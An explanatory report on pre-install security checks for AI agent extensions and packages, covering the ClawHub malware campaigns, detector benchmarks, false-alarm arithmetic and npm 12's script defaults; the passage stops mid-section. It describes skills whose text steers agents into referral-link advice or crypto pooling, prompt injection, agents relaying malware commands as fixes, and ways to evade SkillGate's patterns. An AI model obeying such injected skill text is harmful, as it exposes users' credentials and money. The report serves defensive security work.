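# Security checks before an AI agent's tools are installed: package managers, agent interfaces and continuous integration

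## What agents install and when it can be checked

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools, such as a shell, a file editor or a web service. Examples include Claude Code and Cursor, which write software, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that spread quickly in early 2026. An agent gains abilities when somebody installs an extension, which is code or instructions that a third party wrote. Many extensions come from registries, public catalogues where almost anyone can publish. A harmful extension can steal passwords or give an outsider control of the machine as soon as it runs, so security companies and the developers of package managers and agents have built checks that examine an extension before it is installed and can block it.

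### What an extension can do

A package is a bundle of code that a package manager downloads from a registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). Coding agents often install packages because the programs they write depend on them. The code runs when a program imports it. Some packages also carry install scripts, which the package manager runs during installation. Either way, the code has the permissions of the user who started it, so it can read that user's documents and SSH keys and send them anywhere.

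A skill is a folder of written instructions, usually in a file called SKILL.md. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical skill as having a header with a name and a description of when to load the skill, a body of instructions phrased as commands, and often some templates or shell and Python scripts. When the agent judges the skill relevant to its task, it copies the text into its context, which is the text the language model uses to decide what to do next.

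An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Some servers run on the user's machine with the user's permissions. Others run remotely and cannot access local files directly, but their replies enter the agent's context and could lead the agent to run harmful commands in its shell. A plugin bundles components such as skills and MCP servers for one particular agent, and can do whatever those components can do.

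Snyk (2026), a company that sells security tools to developers, lists what a skill inherits from OpenClaw: shell access, permission to read and change files, credentials in environment variables and configuration files, the ability to send email and chat messages, and memory that persists between sessions. An npm install script on a developer's laptop also runs with the developer's permissions, and nothing isolates it unless someone has set up a container or sandbox, so Snyk overstates the difference when it describes packages as running in isolation. A skill does add the agent's own access to other services. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, notes that a malicious skill can act through sessions in which the agent has already logged in.

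Skills can also do harm without running code, which a malicious package cannot. A skill's text steers the agent as soon as it enters the context, so a harmful sentence can be enough. Unit 42 found two skills of this sort on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. One, called money-radar, posed as an adviser on banks and brokerages. Its SKILL.md told the agent to download a list of about 60 financial products before answering any question and always to recommend them through the publisher's referral links. The download was ordinary, and the harm came from the advice. The other, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet ahead of a token launch, in which the operator bought first and at the lowest price. Tools that search source code for dangerous patterns have nothing to match in either set of instructions.

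Text-only attacks were rare among the malicious skills that researchers caught early on. All 76 that Snyk's reviewers confirmed in February 2026 contained malicious code patterns, often as commands written into the instructions. In 91%, the attacker had also added prompt injection, text that tries to override the agent's other instructions. Malicious code is easier to recognise than bad advice, so the true share of text-only attacks may be higher.

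### One install, step by step

Suppose a user asks OpenClaw for the odds on Polymarket, a betting market on future events, and the agent looks for a skill that can supply them. Installing the skill then takes six steps, and a security check can run at any of them.

| Step | Where a check can sit | Evidence available there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user or the agent names an extension | The agent's tool interface, or a wrapper around the install command | The name, and any list of known good or bad names |
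| The installer resolves the name to a version | The package manager, or a proxy in front of the registry | Publisher, version, release date, content hash |
| The installer fetches and unpacks the files | The package manager, a wrapper, or a build server | Every file in the extension, but nothing hosted elsewhere |
| Install scripts run | The package manager or a sandbox | The scripts' text and, in a sandbox, their behaviour |
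| The agent loads the extension | The agent's tool interface, or a proxy in front of it | The exact text about to enter the context |
| The extension runs | The agent's tool interface or the operating system | Actual commands, file accesses and connections |

The evidence improves further down the table, but the chance of preventing harm shrinks. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes this tradeoff in general terms. It says that one can inspect code and configuration but not behaviour before deployment, and that one can observe and stop live actions during execution, but only within the monitoring system's boundary.

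A check on the name alone is quick and can catch some malicious skills, though it has little information to use. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) lists 29 malicious skills that borrowed or misspelt the name of ClawHub's own command-line tool, such as clawhubb and cllawhub. Once the installer has resolved the name, a check can also use the publisher's record, but on ClawHub that record was weak evidence. In early 2026 anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there, and even an old account was little evidence that a skill was safe. Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* describes an account from 2016 that uploaded both clean and malicious skills, which suggests that somebody had stolen it. The exact version matters too, because a publisher can add malicious code to a skill that was clean when people first installed it.

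An audit can first read the whole extension when it is unpacked. One of the skills that Koi examined, better-polymarket, did search Polymarket, but its author had placed a malicious command inside the search function, around line 180. The command fetched a script from a remote server and ran it, giving the attacker an open shell on the machine. An audit of the unpacked files could find that line. A check of only the install scripts would have missed it, because the command ran when the agent used the skill. The audit could not have read the remote script, which was not part of the download and which the attacker could replace at any time.

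Other attacks happen during installation. Bitdefender found a skill whose setup script displayed a message about an Apple software update while opening a hidden connection to the attacker's server. Install scripts in packages also let attackers run code at that stage, and npm has since changed how it handles them.

Some extensions skip one or more of the six steps. A user can copy a skill by hand into the agent's configuration folder, or clone it from a Git repository, without using a registry or package manager. A remote MCP server needs only an entry in a configuration file. Its content arrives later, in replies to the agent's requests, so an install-time audit has no files to read. Yang and colleagues built SkillGate partly for this reason. It runs as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers and screens the servers' replies before they reach the model.

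### The three parts of a gate

A gate is a point where an install goes ahead, stops or waits for approval. It needs an audit to gather evidence about the extension and a policy that maps that evidence to an action: allow, warn, quarantine or block. For doubtful cases, it also needs either a person to decide or a default that applies when nobody does.

SkillGate audits a skill by searching its text for 530 suspicious patterns and sending the passages around any match to a language model, which returns a label (safe, suspicious or malicious) and a confidence between 0 and 1. If nothing matches, the skill counts as safe. The default policy blocks a skill labelled malicious with confidence of 0.7 or above, quarantines one labelled suspicious at 0.5 or above, and gives a warning for one labelled suspicious below 0.5. The published defaults don't specify an action for a malicious label below 0.7,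 so an operator would want to add one before relying on the policy.

SkillGate handles uncertain cases differently depending on where it runs. As a proxy, it puts a quarantined file in a folder for a person to review and possibly allow. Yang and colleagues also provide a wrapper around the common install command for skills. The wrapper uses the same audit and verdicts, but it aborts the install if the verdict is quarantine.

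A much cruder gate relies on user reports. After the attacks of early 2026, OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, added a rule under which ClawHub hides any skill that three different users have reported. The rule uses a count of complaints in place of an audit, so it depends on somebody installing the skill first. ClawHub later added automated scanners and blocked the skills they flagged as malicious. In May 2026, however, Unit 42 found a password-stealing skill there that users could still download because the automated audit had returned no verdict. Since ClawHub allowed undecided skills by default, an attacker needed only to avoid a verdict.

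### The ClawHub campaign of February 2026

The skill registry ClawHub opened in January 2026 with fewer than 2,000 skills and held nearly 50,000 by April, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January alone, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills. The next day Koi, a security company that had audited the whole registry, disclosed the campaign and named it ClawHavoc.

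The attackers published skills that promised cryptocurrency tracking, YouTube summaries or Google Workspace access, with long, professional-looking documentation. Under "Prerequisites", they claimed that the skill would not work without a further download. Windows users got a link to a ZIP archive with a password, which keeps antivirus scanners from looking inside. Mac users got a command to paste into a terminal that fetched Atomic Stealer, a program that copies saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. In the version that Bitdefender describes, the agent presented the command to the user as the fix for an error. The method needed no software flaw. The skill contained text and a link, and the malware sat on other servers, so an antivirus scan of the skill's files would have found no malicious program. An audit of the instructions could have flagged the password-protected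 download and the terminal command.

Later accounts often report 1,184 malicious skills, about a fifth of the registry. Yang and colleagues repeat both figures, citing a LinkedIn post. The two figures seem to come from separate counts. Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's history up to 5 February, including those the registry had already removed. It put the number of skills still on the platform at 3,498, so adding the removed ones back would make the malicious share roughly a quarter. The share of a fifth matches Bitdefender's first scans, which found almost 900 malicious skills, nearly 20% of the packages.

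| Count | Malicious skills | Counted among | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koi, 1 February | 341 | 2,857 skills, the whole registry | 12% |
| Bitdefender, early February | Almost 900 | About 5,000 skills | Nearly 20% |
| Snyk, 5 February | 76 | 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second registry, skills.sh | 2% |
| Antiy, 5 February | 1,184 | Everything ClawHub had ever held | Roughly 25% |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 | More than 10,700 skills | Under 8% |

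The estimates differ partly because they were made at different times, while attackers uploaded skills in bulk, the registry removed them in bulk, and legitimate skills kept arriving. Definitions explain some of the remaining difference. Snyk counted only payloads that a human reviewer had confirmed. The 1,467 "malicious payloads" in its headline are actually all the skills with any security flaw, including careless handling of passwords. Counts differ even for a single account, hightower6eu. VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-scanning service, had found 314 malicious skills from it and was still counting, while Bitdefender reported 354 and Antiy 677. It seems safe to say that ClawHub carried several hundred malicious skills at the start of February, more than a tenth of its stock, but the exact share is unreliable.

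Antiy attributed all 1,184 packages to 12 accounts, and two of those accounts had uploaded 90% of the packages. Blocking a publisher after its first confirmed malicious skill would have removed most of the campaign, at least until the attackers registered new accounts. The number of people harmed is unknown. Antiy counted 14,285 downloads for 60 malicious skills that were still online, but a download could lead to infection only if the victim or the agent also followed the instructions.

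### A later campaign: TrojanPony

A campaign that began in July 2026 did not need the victim's cooperation. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the security company AIR Security found an attacker publishing "improved" copies of popular skills and plugins for coding agents on GitHub. Each copy contained a renamed but genuine, validly signed updater from the text editor Notepad++. When the updater started, it loaded a malicious library from the same folder, and the library installed a trojan that can steal credentials.

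Two skills used the same kit but started the updater at different times. The skill ponytail-improved started it during installation, while agents-council started it each time the agent used the skill. A check limited to install scripts would have stopped the first but missed the second. Both shipped an executable file that an audit of the unpacked folder could have flagged.

AIR Security counted 487 public repositories with the kit on 26 November 2026. Of these, 413 were forks, which kept the kit in circulation after the original account had disappeared. Because the total includes these forks, as well as a fake video game and 20 legitimate projects that the attacker had altered with a stolen access token, it is not a count of malicious skills. One of the malicious skills was still on skills.sh, where its page showed three independent security audits, all marked "pass".

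## How a pre-install audit decides, how often it errs and how long it takes

An audit can fail by passing a malicious extension or by flagging a harmless one. Recall is the share of malicious extensions that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless extensions that it flags. How far a user can trust an alarm depends on precision, the share of flagged extensions that are malicious. Precision falls as malware gets rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

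### Four kinds of audit

The simplest audit checks an extension against a list of known malware. It compares a hash of the files, or short signature sequences inside them, with those from earlier attacks. Some wrappers around install commands look up the package name and version instead. Lookups rarely flag anything harmless. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), a test on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, VirusTotal raised only 4 false alarms. But it caught only 21.6% of the malicious skills, because the harmful step is often a plausible prerequisite that contains no known signature. VirusTotal ranked among the best detectors on the 703 malicious skills that came from real registries, probably because real attackers reuse their own work. When Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, removed duplicates and overlaps with other collections, only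 193 of the 703 remained.

Pattern rules describe suspicious features in general terms, so they can catch an attack that nobody has reported yet. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, a free scanner for skills, launched with 64 patterns, including commands that download a script and run it, code that reads SSH keys, and text that tells the agent to ignore its safety constraints. A few rules use taint tracking, which follows data through a program and can show that a password from an environment variable ends up in a network request. Each match adds points: 50 if critical, 25 if high, 10 if medium and 5 if low. The scanner multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts, and recommends against installing any skill that scores above 50. Two high-severity matches give a text-only skill 50 points and a "caution", but with a script the skill would score 65 and get a "do not install".

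A language model can also judge an extension by reading it and assessing whether its behaviour fits its stated purpose. This means it can recognise a harmful request written in ordinary prose. Yang, Ying and colleagues tested Skill Scanner, an open-source tool from Cisco, on a set of skills whose attacks were mostly plain-language instructions. The scanner's rules alone found 7.5% of the malicious skills, and adding a model raised that to 96.8%.

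Tools combine the model with the rules in different ways, which affects the false-positive rate. In Skill Scanner, the model can add findings but can't remove a rule's findings, so it can raise the false-positive rate but not lower it. In SkillSpector's optional second pass, a model discards findings it cannot confirm, and the rate can go up or down. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses models to list the capabilities that a skill's documentation declares and those that its code implements, and then to examine the differences.

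The fourth kind of audit runs the extension in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and records which files it opens, which commands it starts and where it connects. This provides evidence of actual behaviour, but only behaviour triggered during the trial.

### Harmless and malicious code use the same functions

A JavaScript function that runs shell commands can start a build tool in one package and open a remote shell for an attacker in another. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this as a gap between capability (what code can do) and intent (what its author wants it to do). They ran 11 detectors, some in several variants, on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages, and read each tool's rules to learn why it succeeded or failed.

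Tools that flag packages for what they are able to do catch nearly all malware, but they also flag so many harmless packages that they are almost useless as gates. Packj, in its static mode, flags any package that uses any of 56 sensitive functions. It found 98.7% of the malware but also flagged about 86% of the harmless packages (6,234). Tools that flag a package only when its code shows malicious intent raise few false alarms but miss much more malware. For example, one of GENIE's rules matches only if at least three pieces of information about the machine flow into the same web request. Nearly every package that GENIE flagged was malicious, but it found less than half of the malware.

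The study ranks tools by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. GuardDog, which tracks data from sensitive sources to the network and keeps a list of known legitimate install scripts, reached 93.32%, the best result without a language model. IntelGuard, which uses one, reached 95.98%. The highest F1 in the study, 97.02%, came from combining IntelGuard with MalPacDetector, a machine-learning tool, and flagging a package if either tool flagged it.

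Two audits that use the same model can differ widely in how much malware they find. IntelGuard found 94%, while SocketAI, which Guo, Liu and colleagues rebuilt from its published description, found 44%. SocketAI's prompts tell the model to challenge its earlier findings, and the model often withdrew correct ones. IntelGuard first retrieves similar known malware from a knowledge base built from more than 8,000 threat reports, so the model can compare the code with those examples.

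In 1,362 of the malicious packages (21.2%), the whole attack was in the install scripts declared in package.json, so a tool that reads only JavaScript files cannot find it. GuardDog does read package.json, and one of the two rules that produce over 90% of its detections concerns install scripts. But popular build tools such as husky and prisma also use install scripts for ordinary purposes, so the presence of one is only weak evidence that a package is malicious.

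These scores probably overstate how well a gate would do against new attacks. About 80% of the malware used no evasion technique, and the experts who labelled the packages looked for malicious code in the places that GuardDog and another tool had flagged, which may favour GuardDog. Scores also fall over time. One machine-learning detector caught 87% of the malware published in 2021 but 39% of that published in 2023, after attackers had switched to shorter and plainer code. However, the harmless packages make the scores look worse than they would with a typical mix, because they were all popular packages, which tend to be large and to trigger more false alarms than average.

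### SkillGate, step by step

SkillGate combines pattern rules with a model so that the model reads as little as possible. Yang, Fu and colleagues took 428 of its 530 patterns from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and the other 102 from community rules in the Sigma format. A match only sends the file to the model and does not count as a verdict.

Suppose a skill is described as a helper for the numerical library NumPy, but its "health check" reads the user's private SSH key and uploads it with a curl command. A pattern for uploads of local files would match this command. SkillGate then extracts the match with 500 characters on either side, drops passages that nearly coincide, and joins up to 20 of them, to a limit of 8,000 characters. It adds the skill's name and file path so that the model can connect the SSH key upload to a supposed NumPy helper. The model, by default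 OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, then classifies the skill, and SkillGate blocks it if the result is a confident "malicious".

Yang, Fu and colleagues tested the gate on 1,500 harmless skills from public repositories and 150 malicious ones that people had made by inserting attacks into real skills by hand. They compared it with ClawVet, which applies 54 fixed patterns, and with Cisco's Skill Scanner. They also measured what each stage of their own design contributes.

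| Audit | Recall | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SkillGate | 76.9% | 1.13% |
| SkillGate's patterns, no model | 90.0% | 27.1% |
| SkillGate's model on every file, no patterns | 80.4% | 1.76% |
| ClawVet | 89.3% | 50.4% |
| Skill Scanner, rules only | 47.3% | 17.4% |
| Skill Scanner with a model | 18.0% | 0.73% |

The model cleared 389 of the 406 harmless skills that the patterns had flagged, but it also wrongly cleared about 20 malicious ones. The remaining false alarms came mainly from documentation that contained encoded text, which attackers also use to hide commands. Three runs on the same files produced 7, 24 and 20 false alarms, or rates between 0.5% and 1.6%.

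The main limit is the assumption that the attacker does not know SkillGate is there and has not read its rules. The rules are public, so an attacker could rewrite a skill until no pattern matches, and the skill would then never reach the model. Each passage is at least 1,000 characters long, so about eight of them fill the 8,000-character limit. An attacker could therefore also put enough harmless matches at the top of a file to use up the limit, and place the real command further down.

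Yang, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that results on hand-made attacks may not apply to real campaigns. The version of SkillGate that wraps the install command collects only a package's Markdown files for the audit, so it would not have read the search function that contained better-polymarket's hidden command.

Skill Scanner's 18% recall in the table may be due more to the settings used in the SkillGate test than to the tool. That test counted only findings that Skill Scanner rated critical. Yang, Ying and colleagues also counted those rated high when they tested the same scanner, with a different model, on 300 skills that appear to come from the same collection. They got an F1 of 0.927, which requires a recall of at least 86%.

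### One scanner, five sets of results

Researchers have tested Skill Scanner more often than any other tool, and its results show that a buyer can learn little from a single pair of error rates. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested it on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills and counted any alert as a detection. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested it on skills from sources excluded from the study's training data. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a fifth test.

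| Test | Setting of Skill Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang, Fu and colleagues | Rules, medium severity or above | 47% | 17% |
| Yang, Ying and colleagues | Rules, high severity or above | 36% | 12% |
| Yang, Ying and colleagues | With the model Qwen3.6 | 95% | 18% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Default, any alert | 91% | 55% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | With a small local model | 85% | 67% |
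| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Rules and data-flow analysis | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Li and colleagues | With a model, on SkillTrustBench | 97% | 54% |

Much of the variation in error rates comes from the threshold, since a gate that reacts to any alert catches more malicious skills but also raises more false alarms. Results also depend on which skills are tested. *MaliciousSkillBench* found no detector that combined high recall with few false alarms on unfamiliar sources. A simple word-frequency classifier caught 95.6% of the malicious skills in that test but flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones.

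Yang, Ying and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, covering six detectors, three models and seven sets of skills, with a total of 886 malicious skills and 591 harmless ones. The best result came from Skill Vetter, a skill that instructs a coding agent to inspect another skill file by file. With Qwen3.6, an open model, it caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. With GPT-5.4 it caught 94.6% but wrongly flagged 30.8%. ClawHub's own rule engine never flagged a harmless skill but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones.

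The researchers also read the detectors' reports to find the causes of errors. Of the false alarms they examined, the largest group (36%) involved access to passwords, settings or other local data. One detector blocked a skill for making phone calls because the skill sent an API key to the phone service that had issued it, although this is the normal way to log in.

Detectors that use a model often identified the attack but still approved the skill. Skill Vetter did this in 151 of its 177 misses, most often because the skill contained no executable code of its own. The same reasoning would justify approving the ClawHavoc skills, whose text sent users elsewhere to get the malware. Instructing Skill Vetter to consider whether a sensitive operation serves the skill's purpose, along with other changes, reduced its false alarms with GPT-5.4 from about 66 to 9 on one set of 150 harmless skills,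 and it also missed fewer attacks.

Verdicts can also change from one run to the next. Across three runs on a set of skills from real registries, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard gave inconsistent verdicts on 64% of the skills, and SkillSpector with a model did so on 57%. The overall scores hardly changed, because errors in one direction replaced errors in the other. This is a problem for a gate, because a user who gets a "block" can run the audit again and may get a different verdict.

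### What a trial run adds

A trial run can settle some questions that reading cannot, but like reading, it can't reliably show intent on its own. When Packj traced npm packages as they ran, it caught 95% of the malware but also flagged 64% of the harmless packages. Li and colleagues' SkillSentry is designed to address this by treating the audit as a controlled experiment.

SkillSentry starts by listing the files, operations and destinations the skill needs for its advertised task. It then reads the skill's instructions and code for behaviour that might exceed that list, and plans a test for each case. Every test uses two simulated environments, one with only what the task requires and the other with an added decoy, such as a fake credential, that the task gives the skill no reason to touch. The agent performs the same task in both, once with the skill and once without it. SkillSentry discards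 any action that also happens without the skill, then checks that the remaining action was completed, that the skill's files account for it, and that the task did not require it. If a test never reaches the suspected behaviour, the verdict is "unresolved" instead of "safe".

The skill oura-briefing shows how a trial run can reveal behavior that reading a skill misses. Its documentation says it deletes temporary files only after the user confirms, and Skill Vetter accepted this statement. SkillSentry planted decoy files in the folder and ran the task with and without the skill, without confirming anything. The files disappeared only when the skill was active. The benchmark labels the skill harmful, but the missing confirmation could just as well be due to carelessness as malice, and a trial run cannot show which.

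On the SkillTrustBench benchmark, SkillSentry had a recall of 96.1% and a false-positive rate of 4.15%, while Skill Scanner with a model had a similar recall but flagged more than half of the harmless skills. On *MalSkillBench*, Skill Vetter did slightly better than SkillSentry, with an F1 of 97.4% against 96.4%. The trial run helped mainly when malicious skills were disguised. Li and colleagues used four published techniques that rewrite a malicious skill without changing what it does. With each technique, Skill Vetter caught at most 22% of the malicious skills, while SkillSentry caught at least 76%.

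When Li and colleagues turned off the initial code-reading stage and relied on trial runs alone, recall fell to 8% on SkillTrustBench and 4% on *MalSkillBench*, because tasks chosen without knowledge of the code seldom triggered the harmful behaviour. Malware can also check whether it is in a test environment and avoid doing anything harmful there. Guo, Liu and colleagues found such checks in only 81 of their 6,420 malicious npm packages, perhaps because npm did not scan packages before publishing them.

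### When malware is rare, most alarms are false

All of these tests contain a much higher proportion of malware than a registry normally does. In principle, this doesn't change recall or the false-positive rate, but it makes precision look much better than it would be in use. If a registry had 100,000 skills and 100 were malicious, SkillGate, with the error rates from its own test, would flag about 77 of the malicious skills. It would also flag about 1,129 (1.13%) of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 6% of its 1,206 alarms would be correct.

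In general, if *r* is recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *p* the malicious share of all skills, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The first term, *rp*, is the share of all skills that are malicious and flagged, and *f*(1 − *p*) is the share that are harmless and flagged. The SkillGate test had 150 malicious skills among 1,650, so *p* was 9.1%. The table applies the formula to several audits, using the rates from the tests above. Those tests used different skills, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

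| Audit | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at *p* = 9.1% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SkillGate | 76.9% | 1.13% | 87% | 41% | 6% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 96% | 69% | 18% |
| SkillSentry | 96.1% | 4.15% | 70% | 19% | 2% |
| Skill Vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 60% | 13% | 1% |
| ClawVet | 89.3% | 50.4% | 15% | 2% | 0.2% |

When *p* is small, the false-positive rate affects precision far more than recall does. At a malicious share of 0.1%, raising SkillGate's recall from 76.9% to 100% would lift precision only from 6% to 8%, while halving its false-positive rate instead would lift precision to 12%. Small errors in measuring *f* also change precision a lot. At a malicious share of 1%, the lowest and highest false-alarm counts from SkillGate's three runs would give precisions of about 62% and 33%.

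The share of skills that are malicious varies by registry and over time, and an alarm deserves more trust when that share is higher. Yang, Ying and colleagues cite an earlier study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. When they checked those 157, they could confirm malicious intent in only 95, or about 0.1% of the total. At that share, only about 1 in 16 SkillGate alarms would be correct. During a campaign in early February 2026, when more than a tenth of ClawHub's skills were malicious, almost 9 in 10 of SkillGate's alarms would have been correct.

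An audit with low precision can still be useful. In the example with 100,000 skills, a reviewer would have to read only 1,206 of them and would find three quarters of the malware. The chance that a skill is malicious also drops from 1 in 1,000 before the audit to about 1 in 4,300 if it passes. Low precision becomes a problem when a gate treats each alarm as proof, or passes it to a user who has already seen fifteen false alarms.

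### SkillSpector in one company's trial

Workloft, which runs its own fleet of agents, met this problem when it scanned the skills its agents already used. Churchill (September 2026) reported in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* that SkillSpector had advised against 15 of 53 installed skills, almost all of them official plugins from vendors. The scanner had flagged one passage as prompt injection because it quoted a typical attack to warn the agent about it.

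A larger trial followed in November. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran SkillSpector without its model stage on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They read all 276 findings that the scanner rated high or critical, and none pointed to anything malicious. Seven accurately described risky settings or habits, and the other 269 (97.5%) were false alarms. They did not read another 5,174 findings, which came from one rule that fired on every npm dependency bundled with two plugins.

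The 97.5% is a share of findings, so it is not a false-positive rate. One skill can produce dozens of findings. A gate that blocks on any high or critical finding would have stopped 41 of the 107 extensions, or 38%. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* recommends roughly that policy for releases, with such findings blocking a release until somebody fixes them or formally accepts the risk.

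Alfred and Bob also planted ten malicious skills of their own, and the gate blocked nine. The tenth had a JavaScript file that sent the machine's environment variables to a remote server. SkillSpector detected the transfer but rated it medium because its taint tracking did not cover JavaScript. If the gate had used the scanner's overall score, with its threshold of 50, it would have passed four of the ten.

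This is one firm's small test, using attacks the testers wrote themselves, and a result of nine out of ten comes from too few cases to estimate recall. On their larger collection, Yang, Ying and colleagues measured 52% recall for SkillSpector's rules, based on the scanner's overall recommendation instead of single findings. The false alarms are easier to believe because they match SkillSpector's results on ClawHub. In the reports that Yang, Ying and colleagues collected on 84,560 skills there, it recommended against installing 45.8% of them. Even if one skill in ten were malicious, most of those warnings would be wrong.

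NVIDIA puts SkillSpector's precision at about 87% after a model filters the findings. Without knowing what share of the test set was malicious, readers can infer little from that figure about how often an alarm would be right on a user's machine.

### How long an audit takes

SkillGate needed 139 milliseconds for a file in which no pattern matched and 2,208 milliseconds for one that went to the model. In the test, 67.2% of files took the short route and 32.8% the long one, so the average delay was

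0.672 × 139 ms + 0.328 × 2,208 ms = 93.4 ms + 724.2 ms ≈ 818 ms

The third of files that need the model account for nearly nine tenths of the average time. Harmless skills alone would average slightly less, about 700 milliseconds, because the patterns matched only 27.1% of them.

Skill Scanner, which sent every file to the same model, took 6,281 milliseconds on average, 7.7 times as long as SkillGate. If every file had taken SkillGate's long route, SkillGate would have averaged about 2.2 seconds. Skipping that route for some files therefore accounts for a factor of roughly 2.7, and Skill Scanner's slower handling of each file accounts for the remaining 2.8.

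For one skill, a delay of 0.8 seconds is hard to notice next to the download, which Yang, Fu and colleagues put at between half a second and five seconds. Auditing ten skills in turn takes 8.2 seconds on average, from 1.4 seconds if none needs the model to 22 seconds if all do. If each skill has a 67.2% chance of avoiding the model, the chance that all ten avoid it is about 2% (0.672 to the tenth power). A gate that audited the ten at the same time could finish in a little over two seconds if the model provider accepted simultaneous requests.

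| Audit | Seconds per skill | Ten skills in turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SkillGate | 0.8 | 8 seconds |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 1 to 3.5 | 10 to 35 seconds |
| Skill Scanner with a model | 6 to 69 | 1 to 12 minutes |
| Skill Vetter | 15 to 137 | 2 to 23 minutes |
| SkillSentry | 52 to 119 | 9 to 20 minutes |

The ranges are wide because the studies used different models, computers and skills. Workloft's figure for SkillSpector was about 3.5 seconds, the top of its range. Packages take a similar time each, but there are more of them. Guo, Liu and colleagues measured 2.55 seconds per npm package for GuardDog and 146 seconds for SocketAI. A web application can easily have 300 dependencies, and checking them one after another would take GuardDog almost 13 minutes.

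Model providers also charge by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word. Reading all 1,650 test files in full would have taken about 3.02 million tokens. SkillGate used 0.70 million, 77% fewer, because it sent the model nothing from two thirds of the files and only passages from the rest. Trial runs use far more tokens. SkillSentry fed its model about 37.5 million for 200 skills, or nearly 190,000 per skill.

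More expensive audits were not reliably more accurate. In the comparison by Yang, Ying and colleagues, the cost per skill ranged from 0.04 cents for Skill Scanner with Qwen3.6 to 55 cents for AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4, and the cheaper setup had the higher F1. Skill Vetter cost about 0.1 cents per skill with Qwen3.6 and 51 cents with GPT-5.4, but it was more accurate with Qwen3.6.

An audit that takes minutes fits better in a registry than on a user's machine. The registry can scan each version once, when the author uploads it, and serve the stored verdict to everyone who installs that version. The installer then only has to confirm that its download has the same content hash as the version the registry scanned.

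## Checks built into package managers

A rule built into a package manager covers every install that goes through it, including those an agent starts. npm blocks unapproved install scripts, and several package managers can block very new releases. Like most current built-in rules, these don't assess whether code is malicious. Bun can also send the list of packages to an outside scanner and stop the install if the scanner reports a problem.

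### What npm changed in July 2026

An npm package can list commands in its package.json file under preinstall, install and postinstall. Until version 12, npm ran these scripts without asking, with the user's full permissions. It did this for every dependency, including dependencies of dependencies, so a developer who asked for one package could run scripts from dozens of others. The flag `--ignore-scripts` prevented this, but it also disabled the project's own scripts. The blogger Robert writes that he has almost never seen the flag turned on in production.

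A March 2026 attack on Axios, a library with more than 100 million downloads a week, relied on this behaviour. npm's *Make install scripts opt-in*, the proposal behind version 12, describes how attackers took over the lead maintainer's account and published versions of Axios with one extra dependency. The Axios code never used the dependency, which was added only so that npm would run its postinstall script. That script installed a program that gave the attackers remote control of the machine.

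Other JavaScript package managers had already turned dependency scripts off by default, Yarn in 2020 and pnpm in January 2025. Bun runs them only for trusted packages, but its built-in list includes about 400 packages, and an attacker who compromises one of them can still run a script on every machine that installs it. Most Python packages come as wheels, archives that the installer only unpacks, but a package distributed as source code can still run code during installation.

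npm 12 came out on 8 July 2026. GitHub (2026), which owns npm, had announced its three new defaults in June.

| What `npm install` used to do | npm 12 default | Setting that permits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the install scripts of dependencies | Skip them | `allowScripts` |
| Fetch dependencies from Git repositories | Refuse | `allow-git` |
| Fetch dependencies as archives from other web addresses | Refuse | `allow-remote` |

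The rule on Git closes a loophole in `--ignore-scripts`. A Git dependency could carry a configuration file that replaced Git with another program, which npm would run even with scripts turned off. The rule on remote archives doesn't affect ordinary installs, because npm still accepts archives from the same host as the registry. According to npm's *Config*, both settings also take the value "root", which limits Git or remote dependencies to those the project itself lists. Local files and folders install as before, and the project's own scripts still run.

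### A blocked install and the allowlist

Suppose an agent runs `npm install canvas` to add canvas, a drawing library that compiles part of its code during installation. npm downloads and unpacks the package but skips the install script, so none of the package's code runs. It reports success, then prints a warning that lists the name and version of each blocked package and the command it skipped. Checkmarx's *npm v12 Lifecycle Script Limits* reproduces this warning.

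The command `npm approve-scripts --allow-scripts-pending` lists every package in the project whose scripts still need a decision. The user can then run `npm approve-scripts canvas` to allow the script or `npm deny-scripts canvas` to refuse it. Approval alone doesn't finish the job, since npm tells users to run `npm rebuild` afterwards to execute the approved script. npm stores the decisions in package.json, where they might look like this:

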